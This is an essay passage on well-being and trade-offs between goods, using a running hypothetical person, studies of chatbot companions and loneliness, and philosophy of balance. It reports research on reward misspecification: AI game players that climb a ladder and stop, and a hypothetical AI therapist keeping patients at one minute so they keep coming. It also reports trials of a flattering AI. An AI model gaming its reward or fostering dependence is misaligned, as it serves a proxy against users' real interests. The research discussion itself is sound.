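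Even mild good moods have some drawbacks. In one experiment, people who had just seen funny cartoons did worse on logic problems. In others, people in a good mood were slightly worse at telling strong arguments from weak ones. Lyubomirsky and colleagues think this is because people in a good mood assume that things are going well and rely on familiar shortcuts. A slightly gloomy person may therefore be a better choice for watching the instruments at a nuclear power plant. But people in a good mood can usually think carefully when they know that something is at stake, and the shortcuts make them faster on some complex tasks.

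Mania is the obvious example of a mood that is too high, but it is poor evidence about the top of the ordinary scale of happiness. During a manic episode, someone with bipolar disorder may feel elated or irritable for a week or more, have racing thoughts, hardly sleep, and spend money she doesn't have. The lost sleep and racing thoughts could do much of the damage without the elation. Doctors also diagnose mania only if the episode seriously disrupts the person's life, puts her in hospital or involves psychosis, so we would find harm among people with the diagnosis even if elation caused none.

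A permanently high mood could also do less dramatic harm. Happy people still feel sad or anxious when they get bad news about their own performance, and Lyubomirsky and colleagues think this is part of why they succeed. The bad feeling makes them deal with the problem, and then their mood recovers. A drug or brain electrode that kept Joan delighted whatever happened would remove that feeling. If she hurt a friend's feelings and still felt wonderful, she would be less likely to notice that she ought to apologize.

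## What happens when pleasure gets a cheaper source

When Joan cared only about pleasure, she still gave her friends 4.8 hours of her day off, because they made everything else more enjoyable. But in that example she had no way to enjoy herself without them. Suppose she buys a device that gives her *k* points of pleasure an hour when she is alone, and that having friends doesn't make the device more enjoyable.

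Without the device, her best day gives her 8.69 points in 16 hours, or about 0.543 an hour. Her formula has *constant returns*, which means that half the hours, divided in the same way, give half the pleasure. If she spends *d* hours on the device and divides the rest as before, her total is

$$P = 0.543(16 - d) + kd.$$

Each hour she moves from her friends to the device gains her *k* points and loses her 0.543. If *k* is below 0.543, she never uses the device and sees her friends as much as before. If *k* is above 0.543, every hour is worth moving, so her time with friends drops from 4.8 hours to zero at once.

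She may gain very little from this. At *k* = 0.55, her pleasure rises about 1%, from 8.69 to 8.80. But if each hour with friends is also worth half a point in itself, as in the earlier example, the value of her day falls from 11.1 to 8.8.

Her friends are as good company as ever, but she saw them only because they gave her more pleasure for her time than anything else could, and now something else gives her more. Someone who values a good only as a means therefore has reason to keep it only while no other means yields more for the same amount of time, money or any other scarce resource. Nozick's experience machine would have an enormous *k*, but a *k* of 0.55 is enough to remove her reason for seeing her friends.

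The drop is sudden because the example assumes that each extra hour of an activity adds the same amount of pleasure, but most pleasures fade as they go on. Suppose instead that Joan's pleasure from ordinary life grows with the square root of the hours she gives it. A full day still gives her 8.69 points, but the first hour gives 2.2 and the sixteenth only 0.28. She still spends 30% of these hours with friends.

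| Pleasure per hour from the device | Hours with friends, constant returns | Hours with friends, diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.40 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.54 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2.00 | 0 | 0.1 |

With diminishing returns, Joan never gives up her friends completely, because the first few minutes of ordinary life are better than anything the device offers. But she starts to see less of them when *k* reaches about 0.27, half the earlier figure, and the loss is more gradual.

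The switch may also be hard to reverse. If the device breaks after a year, Joan's best plan is to spend 4.8 hours with her friends again, but she may not have any left. Without them, ordinary life would give her less than 0.543 an hour, so a worse device than the first would be enough to replace it.

### Signals that stop tracking the body's needs

Something similar can happen inside an organism. A brain can't measure survival or health directly, so it relies on signals that usually go with them. Yohan John and colleagues, writing in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, treat the breakdown of such signals as a kind of *proxy failure*, which is much the same idea as Goodhart's law. They discuss both social and biological systems, and use drugs of abuse as their example from the brain.

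Sacco (2024), in *It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making*, a commentary on the article, applies the idea to consumer products. Dopamine cells signal the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. In a simple model of learning, if *r* is the reward, *V* is the expected reward and *α* is the speed of learning, then

$$\delta = r - V, \qquad V_{\text{new}} = V + \alpha\delta.$$

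Suppose some berries are worth 8 to a hungry animal that at first expects nothing from them, and *α* is one half (the numbers are invented). The animal's estimate of their value rises to 4, then 6, then 7, and the signal *δ* fades as the estimate approaches 8. Now suppose a drug that meets no need acts directly on the dopamine cells and keeps the signal at 2 or more, however well the brain predicts the drug. The estimate then rises by at least 1 with every dose and never levels off.

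Sacco thinks many modern products work somewhat like the drug. The reward system evolved where resources were scarce, so an animal could rarely set off the signal without also getting something it needed. Manufacturers can now make products that set it off directly, and people pursue them at the expense of their health. The commentary presents no new data, and I suspect its argument describes addiction much better than an ordinary liking for sweets.

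Sacco also stresses that the dopamine signal serves learning and doesn't measure pleasure. A product could therefore take up Joan's evenings even if she enjoyed it less than the choir. Something similar may have happened to the rats that stimulated themselves with current. If Joan were successfully maximizing pleasure, she would notice that she enjoyed the product less and go back to her friends.

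### Chatbots as a source of company

Chatbot companions are a good test of these ideas because they are cheap, always available, and made to provide some of what friends provide. To work like Joan's device, a chatbot has to relieve loneliness at least as well as people do for the same effort. If it does, we should expect users to spend less time with people.

Talking to a chatbot for 15 minutes relieves loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) had people rate their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after spending 15 minutes on one of five activities.

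| Activity | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they took for a person | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to a person | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 (not significant) |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot did about as well as the person, but the person was a stranger from the same website for paid online work. Each group also had only 32 to 58 people, after the researchers excluded about half of the participants for failing a comprehension check. In a larger experiment, a caring companion lowered loneliness by 8.7 points, while an unemotional assistant built on the same model lowered it by 2.1. The difference seemed to come mainly from participants feeling heard.

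The relief doesn't seem to last until the next day. When 314 people talked to the companion for 15 minutes every day for a week, their loneliness fell by about 6 points during each conversation. But their loneliness just before the conversations averaged 36.6, while a control group that only filled in the questionnaire averaged 37.1 on the second day and 33.1 on the fifth. De Freitas and colleagues tracked loneliness in this study, so we can't tell from it whether the users saw less of their friends.

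UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which 296 first-semester students texted another new student every day, chatted with a supportive chatbot, or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted each other became less lonely. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) puts the drop at about 9%, compared with 2% for both the chatbot and the journal. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suggests that people get a lot from a chatbot but never have the chance to give something back. If so, a chatbot doesn't provide the part of friendship that comes from giving.

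### Do chatbot users see less of other people?

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and measured their loneliness and how much time they spent with people. They randomly varied whether ChatGPT communicated in text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or about anything the user liked. Loneliness and socializing both fell very slightly, as we would expect if the chatbot were a substitute for people. But the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

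Participants who talked to the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier and socialized less at the end of the trial, after adjusting for their starting levels (coefficients 0.03 and −0.05). A revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the voices or topics, which leaves the link with longer daily use as the main finding. Because participants chose how long to talk, loneliness that developed during the trial may have led to the heavy use.

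A much larger trial had the comparison group that this one lacked. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked some French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while others carried on as usual. The conversations made people lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with their lives, and led them to eat dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and those who talked to an AI found the conversations pleasant but spent less time with friends and family.

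These people did worse than Joan, who gave up her friends but at least got more pleasure from her device. They spent less time with friends and were also less happy with their lives. The pleasant conversations may have been like an evening of television, which feels good at the time but does more harm later. Fréget suggests instead that talking to an AI can prolong brooding and make someone less inclined to ring a friend. The researchers asked the participants to talk to an AI, so the trial doesn't show how much people would choose to replace their friends with one.

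Two smaller trials found no such loss of time with people or harm to relationships:

- Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had 183 people either chat with a companion or play word games every day for 21 days. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming.
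- Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had people discuss personal matters with an AI every other day for three weeks, in a trial of 1,364 adults. Those with a flattering AI spent as much time with other people as those with a neutral one, but enjoyed it slightly less (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

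The drop in enjoyment seemed to arise partly because people with the flattering AI came to feel almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. If Joan's friends become less enjoyable by comparison, ordinary life gives her less than 0.543 an hour, and a weaker substitute can then displace it. Three weeks may be too short for that shift to show up in how people spend their time.

I think the best evidence that people drop a means when they find an easier one comes from chatbot users who mostly weren't looking for company. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. About 84% of them used ChatGPT mostly to get things done. Over the two weeks, the 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations and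 met people in person more often by 0.18 standard deviations. The gap in time spent socializing grew from day to day, while working hours didn't detectably change.

Some of them said they had started asking friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they used to ask ChatGPT. Joan might once have rung a friend to ask how long to roast a leg of lamb, because that was the easiest way to find out, and heard about the friend's divorce. An AI tells her faster, so she loses a conversation she never knew she relied on.

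The effects were small, and participants knew what they had given up. Dropout was higher in the one-day group (26%) than in the two-week group (14%), though adjusting for this gave similar results. Stopping had no significant effect on mood or broader well-being. So if the AI was replacing human company, it didn't obviously make people less happy, at least within two weeks.

Studies that only follow users fit this picture but can't establish it. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At that point, those most involved with their chatbots spent less time with people and had lower well-being. But the researchers measured involvement and time with people in the same survey, so either could have come first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship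 Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for a year and found that chatbot use predicted later loneliness on one measure, while a lack of connection predicted later chatbot use on another. Both could be true, in which case people who feel disconnected would turn to chatbots and then become lonelier.

### Rats and people who prefer the real thing

Easy pleasures don't always displace others. In experiments that Marco Venniro and colleagues reported from 2018 onwards, rats could press one lever for a drug and another for time with another rat. *What does a dollar mean to you?* summarizes a later experiment with cocaine, in which every rat chose company every time unless it came after a long delay or with a punishment. According to *Dopamine Circuit Mechanisms of Addiction-Like Behaviors*, contact with other rats can protect even animals with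 a long history of taking drugs. *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models* describes another experiment, in which 94% of rats preferred sweetened water to cocaine.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that any intense artificial reward will drive out natural ones. Many older experiments let the animal choose only between a drug and nothing, so they couldn't show what it would give up to get the drug. But *Friend of the Devil* says that drugs outcompete natural rewards in the late stages of addiction, so the preference for company may not last that long.

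But the results don't rule out an easier source of pleasure replacing company. The rats stopped choosing company when the delay was long enough or the punishment severe enough, just as Joan would. In *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse*, rats worked for something closer to her device, the activation of the same brain cells that meeting young rats had activated. That experiment didn't make them choose between the stimulation and the young rats, which is the comparison we would most like to see.

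People can refuse a substitute because they want a friend and not just the feeling of having one, a reason we can't attribute to rats. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people what they wanted from a conversation about a personal problem. Participants wanted emotional support much more from someone close to them than from an AI (a difference of 0.77 standard deviations), but had no clear preference between the two for practical information. The preference for support from people may be less firm than it sounds, because after three weeks, people with the flattering AI were almost as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family.

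Valuing time with friends for its own sake protects it, up to a point. If Joan counts each hour with friends as worth an extra half point, her best day without the device is worth about 0.753 an hour, so she will ignore any device with a *k* below that. If *k* is between 0.543 and 0.753, someone who cares only about pleasure stops seeing her friends entirely, while Joan still spends nine hours with hers. Above 0.753, Joan stops seeing her friends too, because the device is then worth more by her own weights.

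### Treating a means as an end

If leaving friendship out of the target is dangerous, Joan could add it, along with everything else that tends to make her life go well. But some of those things may matter only for what they lead to, so she could make the opposite mistake of including something that isn't good in itself.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study this mistake in machines that learn people's goals from their choices. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them but want to be healthy. A machine that can't tell the difference may reward the vegetables themselves.

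Their main example has three states, which we can turn into a choir. In a week with no concert planned, Joan gets 0 points. Once the choir has an invitation, a week of rehearsal is a chore and costs her 1 point, and the concert that follows is worth 100. The next invitation takes 100 weeks on average. If she rehearses for one week and then performs, she averages

$$\frac{100 - 1}{102} \approx 0.97 \text{ points a week.}$$

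Now suppose her target gives rehearsal 5 points because it leads to concerts. By this target, rehearsing and performing earns about 1.03 points a week, while rehearsing for ever earns 5. So she only rehearses, and her real score is −1 every week, the worst possible.

Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of this kind leads to the worst outcome if the end is valuable enough and occurs rarely enough. They expect trouble more generally when people can easily repeat a step towards what matters but can't often repeat what matters itself. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for instance, a player has to use a ladder to reach a key. AI players that had learned their rewards from human judgements climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

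They also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. Patients normally practise resisting the urge for a minute, then for longer. A therapist rewarded for each success could keep a patient at one minute indefinitely, because a cured patient would stop coming. A companion app that earns money from conversations has a similar incentive, since a user who makes enough friends may stop needing it.

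Whether Joan is making this mistake with her friends depends on what well-being is. Suppose her device gives 0.6 points of pleasure an hour and she turns it down because she values time with friends for its own sake. She gets about 7.5 points from her day instead of the 9.6 she could have had. An objective-list theorist will say that what she kept is worth more than the pleasure she gave up, while a hedonist will say that she is making the mistake, because only pleasure adds to well-being.

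## How much of one good must be given up for another

Joan turned down the device so she could keep seeing her friends, and gave up more than a fifth of the pleasure she could have had. Depending on the shape of the frontier, another person might keep most of her friendships by giving up 1% of her pleasure, or give up half her pleasure and still have hardly any friends.

To compare shapes, let 1 be the most Joan could have of either good, with *a* for pleasure and *b* for friendship. Here are three simple frontiers:

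$$a^2 + b^2 = 1, \qquad a + b = 1, \qquad \sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b} = 1.$$

On a graph, the left equation is a quarter circle that bulges outwards, the middle one is a straight line, and the right one curves inwards towards zero. Suppose Joan starts with all the pleasure she can get and no friendship. The table shows how much friendship she can gain by giving up pleasure.

| Pleasure given up | Friendship gained, quarter circle | Straight line | Inward curve |
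|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 1% | 0.0025% |
| 5% | 31% | 5% | 0.06% |
| 10% | 44% | 10% | 0.26% |
| 50% | 87% | 50% | 8.6% |

Reading the table in the other direction shows how much friendship Joan gives up to maximize pleasure. On the quarter circle, she gives up 14% of the friendship she could have had to gain the last 1% of pleasure. On the inward curve, she gives up almost none for the last 1%, because by then she has almost no friendship left.

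### What bends a frontier

All three shapes can come from dividing a fixed amount of time. Suppose Joan spends a share *x* of her free time on pleasure and the rest on friends, and that

$$a = x^r, \qquad b = (1-x)^r, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a^{1/r} + b^{1/r} = 1.$$

The number *r* says how quickly the returns to time grow or fade.

With *r* = 1/2, returns diminish and the frontier is the quarter circle. Giving up 1% of her pleasure frees about 2% of her time, because the last hours of pleasure added little. Her first hours with friends add the most, so spending the freed time with them gives her 14% of the most she could get from time with friends. With *r* = 1, every hour is worth the same and the frontier is straight, like Karim's.

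With *r* = 2, returns increase and the frontier curves inwards, so half the time yields only a quarter of the good. Learning the violin is a bit like this at the beginning, when someone who plays for an hour a week spends most of it relearning what they forgot since the last lesson. Goods can also interfere with each other. If Joan answers friends' messages while she practises, she may practise badly and be poor company.

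When two goods complement each other, a person can have more of one for the same amount of the other. For example, Joan could spend up to 4.8 hours of her day off with friends and have more friendship without giving up any pleasure.

These percentages depend on how we score the goods. If we squared both of Joan's scores, the quarter circle would become a straight line, even though her life hadn't changed. So "1% of her friendship" means little unless equal steps on the scale are equally valuable, and we don't know that this is true of any friendship scale. The shapes are still useful for asking whether the first hour with friends does more good than the tenth.

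### Keeping the goods apart

If Joan's frontier curves inwards, an even mixture gives her only 0.25 of each good, compared with 0.5 on the straight line and 0.71 on the quarter circle. If what she does one week doesn't affect the next, she would do better to spend half her weeks entirely on one good and half entirely on the other, which would give her an average of 0.5 of each.

Whether alternating works depends on what causes the curve. If the problem is that the activities interrupt each other, separate evenings are enough. But if the skill takes years to build, alternating weeks won't help. She would need to give one decade to the violin and another to something else, and her friendships may not survive the decade of violin.

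People can also specialize. A town with one devoted violinist and one person who knows everybody has more music and more friendship than a town with two people who do a little of each. Places can specialize too. A silent library and a noisy café work better than two rooms where people half-whisper. But the town's total is a good enough measure only if it doesn't matter who has what. The violinist may have no friends, and someone who thinks every life needs friendship won't agree that the town's total makes up for that.

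If the trade-off curve bows outward, Joan does worse by spending half her weeks entirely on one good and half entirely on the other than by pursuing both every week. On a quarter circle, splitting her weeks this way lowers her average from 0.71 of each good to 0.5.

### When balance is itself worth something

The frontier shows which mixtures are possible, but not which is best. The philosopher Thomas Hurka treats these as separate questions in *The Well-Rounded Life* (1987). He represents the value of balance with *indifference curves*, which economists use to connect equally good combinations. If balance matters, an extra unit of knowledge is worth more to someone with a lot of achievement and little knowledge than to someone with a lot of knowledge and little achievement.

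Suppose the value of Joan's life is (√*a* + √*b*)². On the straight frontier, a life with half of each good is worth 2, and a life with all of one and none of the other is worth 1. On the inward frontier, every point is worth exactly 1, because what she loses by mixing the goods cancels what she gains from balance. So even someone who values balance highly may have no reason to choose a balanced life.

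Hurka concludes that for most people the best life involves moderate specialization in one or a few goods. For example, suppose Joan has ten hours a week to divide between painting and history. In either subject, she spends the first few hours on basics, is productive in the middle ones, and is tired in the last couple. The value of her week is the sum of her scores in the two subjects, plus a bonus for balance that depends on the lower score.

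| Hours on painting and history | Scores | No bonus | Bonus of half the lower score | Bonus of the whole lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 10 and 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 and 2 | 9 and 1 | 10 | 10.5 | 11 |
| 5 and 5 | 4 and 4 | 8 | 10 | 12 |

With a moderate bonus, the best plan is mostly painting with a little history. An even split is best only if the preference for balance is strong, and it becomes less attractive as the list of goods grows. Hurka's later list has five goods, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *The Best Things in Life*: pleasure, knowledge, achievement, virtue and friendship. If all five worked like painting and history, two hours on each would give Joan five scores of 1.

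In this example, dabbling produces so little of anything that valuing balance mostly doesn't reward it. Someone who maximizes painting also loses little. With no bonus for balance, ten hours of painting is as good as any other plan, and with the moderate bonus it is about 5% worse than the best plan. The loss would be much larger if the frontier bulged outwards.

### What people say they would choose

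Surveys can provide some evidence of how people value different mixtures of goods, but not of which mixtures they could actually get. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) listed 136 aspects of well-being from philosophy, psychology and economics, then asked Americans to choose between pairs of options that would affect the next four years of their lives. For example, one option might rate "much higher" on health and the other "somewhat higher" on financial security, with everything else equal. A computer picked the aspects and ratings at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each aspect affected people's choices. Their main analysis covers 4,608 people, who each made 11 personal choices of this kind.

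| Aspect | Weight |
|---|---|
| The happiness of your family | 0.43 |
| Your health | 0.42 |
| Being a good, moral person and living by your values | 0.40 |
| The quality of your family relationships | 0.37 |
| How satisfied you are with your life | 0.31 |
| Having people you can turn to in time of need | 0.28 |
| How happy you feel | 0.26 |
| Success at accomplishing your goals | 0.23 |

A weight of 0.26 for feeling happy means that the average answer moved by 26% of the scale when "much higher" happiness switched from one option to the other. The scale ran from strongly preferring one option to strongly preferring the other. Family relationships counted about 1.4 times as much as feeling happy. The difference in weight between feeling happy and having people to turn to is too small to mean anything.

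Respondents apparently didn't choose like hedonists, but their answers may be misleading. "Much higher" could mean a bigger change for family relationships than for mood. Power over others and social status got weights near or below zero, which is hard to believe of people in general. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that respondents reported the preferences they would like to have.

The weights also apply only to modest changes from people's present lives, which seriously limits their use for maximizing. Suppose Joan has 4 points each of pleasure (*a*) and friendship (*b*), and the true value of her life is √(*ab*), which is 4. A little more of either good is then worth the same to her, so a survey would give them equal weights, say 1 each. If she moves to 9 points of pleasure and 1 of friendship, the weighted sum rises from 8 to 10, but the true value falls to 3. When someone values balance,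 a fall in the weighted sum shows that she is worse off, as Benjamin and colleagues explain, but a rise doesn't show that she is better off.

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) addressed the vagueness of "much higher" in a later survey, *What Do People Want?* They collected over a million choices about 126 aspects from 3,358 people, who also rated their current level of each aspect from 0 to 100, and estimated weights per point on that scale. Family relationships again came out as important.

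Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2017), in *Would you choose to be happy?*, posed a starker choice to 6,437 people in the UK and 6,555 in the US. Each pair of lives set one kind of subjective well-being (feeling happy, being satisfied with life, or finding it worthwhile) against one of five other goods. In one pair, for example, you are satisfied with your life but don't have enough money to get by, or the reverse. These are the British results for life satisfaction:

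| The other good | Chose the more satisfied life |
|---|---|
| Health | 31% |
| Income, family or education | 61% to 66% |
| Career success | 77% |

People were somewhat keener on feeling happy than on being satisfied. Across all the brief descriptions, about three-fifths of answers favoured the life with more subjective well-being. Longer descriptions included Michael, who is strong and healthy but grumpy, with a happiness of 4 out of 10, and Justin, who has a painful chronic disease but is cheerful, with a happiness of 8. With these longer descriptions, the share choosing well-being over health rose to between 37% and 49% in the UK and between 46% and 56% in the US.

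Few people always put happiness first. Even when the longer descriptions set feeling happy against the other goods, only about 25% of the British respondents and 30% of the Americans chose the happier life all five times. The 31% is a share of people and doesn't measure how much satisfaction any of them would give up for slightly better health. Each choice was also between a high level and a low one, whereas most real choices lie in the middle of the range.

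A hedonist could reply that people chose health because they expected it to make them happy, whatever the description said. Adler and colleagues asked about happiness directly to try to prevent this. They were responding to an earlier study in which people made choices such as between a job paying $80,000 that allowed 7.5 hours of sleep and one paying $140,000 that allowed 6. In 83% of cases, people chose the option they thought would make them happier. That could mean that they want happiness, or that they expect to be happy if they get what they want.

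Adler and colleagues can't be sure that respondents took the descriptions at face value, though a separate group mostly found such lives believable. In LSE Business Review's *Would you choose to be happy?*, Dolan is inclined to conclude from the results that people ought not to care about things that don't add to their happiness, but he says his co-authors disagree.

People's circumstances also affect their answers. Respondents with high incomes, children or degrees were less likely to choose the happier life. In *Better the devil you know*, Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021) asked 4,000 people about health and happiness and found that happier people tended to choose happiness and healthier people health. People may come to value what they have, or they may have it because they already valued it. If people do come to value what they have, someone who spends years maximizing pleasure may end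 up approving of giving up other goods for it, whatever she thought at the start.

### Raising the baseline of mood

So far Joan has had to give up something else to get more pleasure. The philosopher David Pearce thinks this is largely avoidable. *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) proposes using biotechnology to raise people's baseline mood far above its present level while keeping their mood responsive to events. People would still have better and worse days, but even the worse days would be pleasant.

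We can write Joan's mood as a baseline plus a response to what happens. With a baseline of 5, a good evening that adds 1 puts her at 6, and a quarrel that subtracts 3 puts her at 2. With a baseline of 12, the same events put her at 13 and 9. The quarrel still leaves her 4 points lower than the good evening does, so she has just as much reason to make up with her friend.

Suppose a treatment adds half a point to every one of Joan's waking hours, whatever she is doing, unlike her device, which gave her pleasure only while she was alone. Her best day off goes from 8.69 points to 16.69, and she still spends 4.8 hours of it with her friends. The treatment adds 8 points to every possible plan, so it moves the frontier outwards without changing which point on it is best for her.

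The argument assumes that people respond to differences in mood, not to its absolute level. If Joan apologizes only when she feels bad, a mood of 9 won't prompt her to. There may also be a ceiling, so that if the best possible mood is 10 and her baseline is 9, a good evening and a wonderful one could feel the same. A strict maximizer of pleasure wouldn't choose Pearce's proposal. Such a person would keep the bad days only if they led to enough pleasure later.

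The closest thing to a real example is a Scottish woman described in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019). Doctors noticed her at 66, when she needed only paracetamol after a hand operation that is normally painful. She had two genetic variants that together seem to weaken an enzyme called FAAH. The enzyme breaks down anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Her blood had 70% more anandamide than that of the four people in the comparison group.

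She was talkative, happy and optimistic, and scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression. She said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. She was married, had two children, and was fit and active apart from arthritis. Nothing in the report suggests that her good mood had damaged her relationships or her ability to run her own life.

It does describe many injuries that she didn't feel. She had broken her wrist without pain, and had often cut or burned herself. Scientific American reports that she sometimes took her hand out of a flame only when she smelled burning flesh. Her hip had degenerated badly before she had it replaced at 65, and her thumb was deformed, but neither had hurt. She also had long-standing memory lapses, such as losing words mid-sentence.

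So she had lost the kind of signal that Pearce wants to preserve. Her case doesn't show that a high mood requires this loss, because the same enzyme affects pain, anxiety and memory, and a more selective change might raise mood without dulling pain. It also doesn't show that the two can be separated, because Habib and colleagues didn't measure how her mood responded to events. Someone equally cheerful who felt normal pain would be better evidence for Pearce, but Habib and colleagues came across her because of her painlessness and wouldn't have found such a person that way.

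### Sharing resources between rival ideals

Now imagine people with different ideals dividing all the resources that humanity might one day control. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2021) argue that some of these conflicts would take little sacrifice to settle. They imagine artificial minds that could turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than people can. Someone who wants the greatest total well-being would give everything to these minds, while most people would rather keep everything for humans.

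Shulman and Bostrom suggest giving the artificial minds 99.99% of the wealth and humans 0.01%. For someone who cares about the total, this is about 99.99% as good as giving the artificial minds everything. For ordinary human purposes, it may be over 90% as good as humans getting everything, because the wealth is so enormous that 0.01% of it would still make everyone extremely rich. This frontier bulges much further outward than the quarter circle, where giving up 0.01% of one good yields only 1.4% of the other.

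The trade is this favorable because human wants level off and the total-maximizer's don't. The advantage disappears if both sides want as much as possible. For example, if one group wants unlimited pleasure, another wants unlimited knowledge, and neither good helps to produce the other, the frontier between them is a straight line. In that case, 0.01% of the resources produces 0.01% of the maximum achievable amount of either good.

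In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), one of the *Better Futures* essays, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that on many moral views, a future that most people would call wonderful could still fall far short of the best one. One reason is that the value of a future may be more like a product of many factors than a sum. If each of ten factors reaches 90% of its best level, the product is only about 35% of the maximum, so a compromise that loses a little on every factor would lose most of the value.

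In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse consider whether people with different ideals could bargain their way to a good result. They sometimes can, even when one group wants as much pleasure as possible and another wants as much knowledge as possible. If minds that enjoy learning produce 90% as much pleasure as the most efficient pleasure-makers and 90% as much knowledge as the most efficient learners, filling the world with them gives each group 90% of its ideal, while splitting the world gives each group 50%. But if the best pleasure-makers produce pleasure a thousand times more efficiently than anything that also learns, the group that wants pleasure will prefer the split.

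Bargaining also has dangers. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a group could try to extract concessions by threatening to create something another group abhors, and that some groups might carry out their threats. Some ideals also concern the whole world instead of a share of it. Someone who thinks a universe of euphoric nervous tissue is an abomination may not be satisfied with a comfortable planet where she can't see it.
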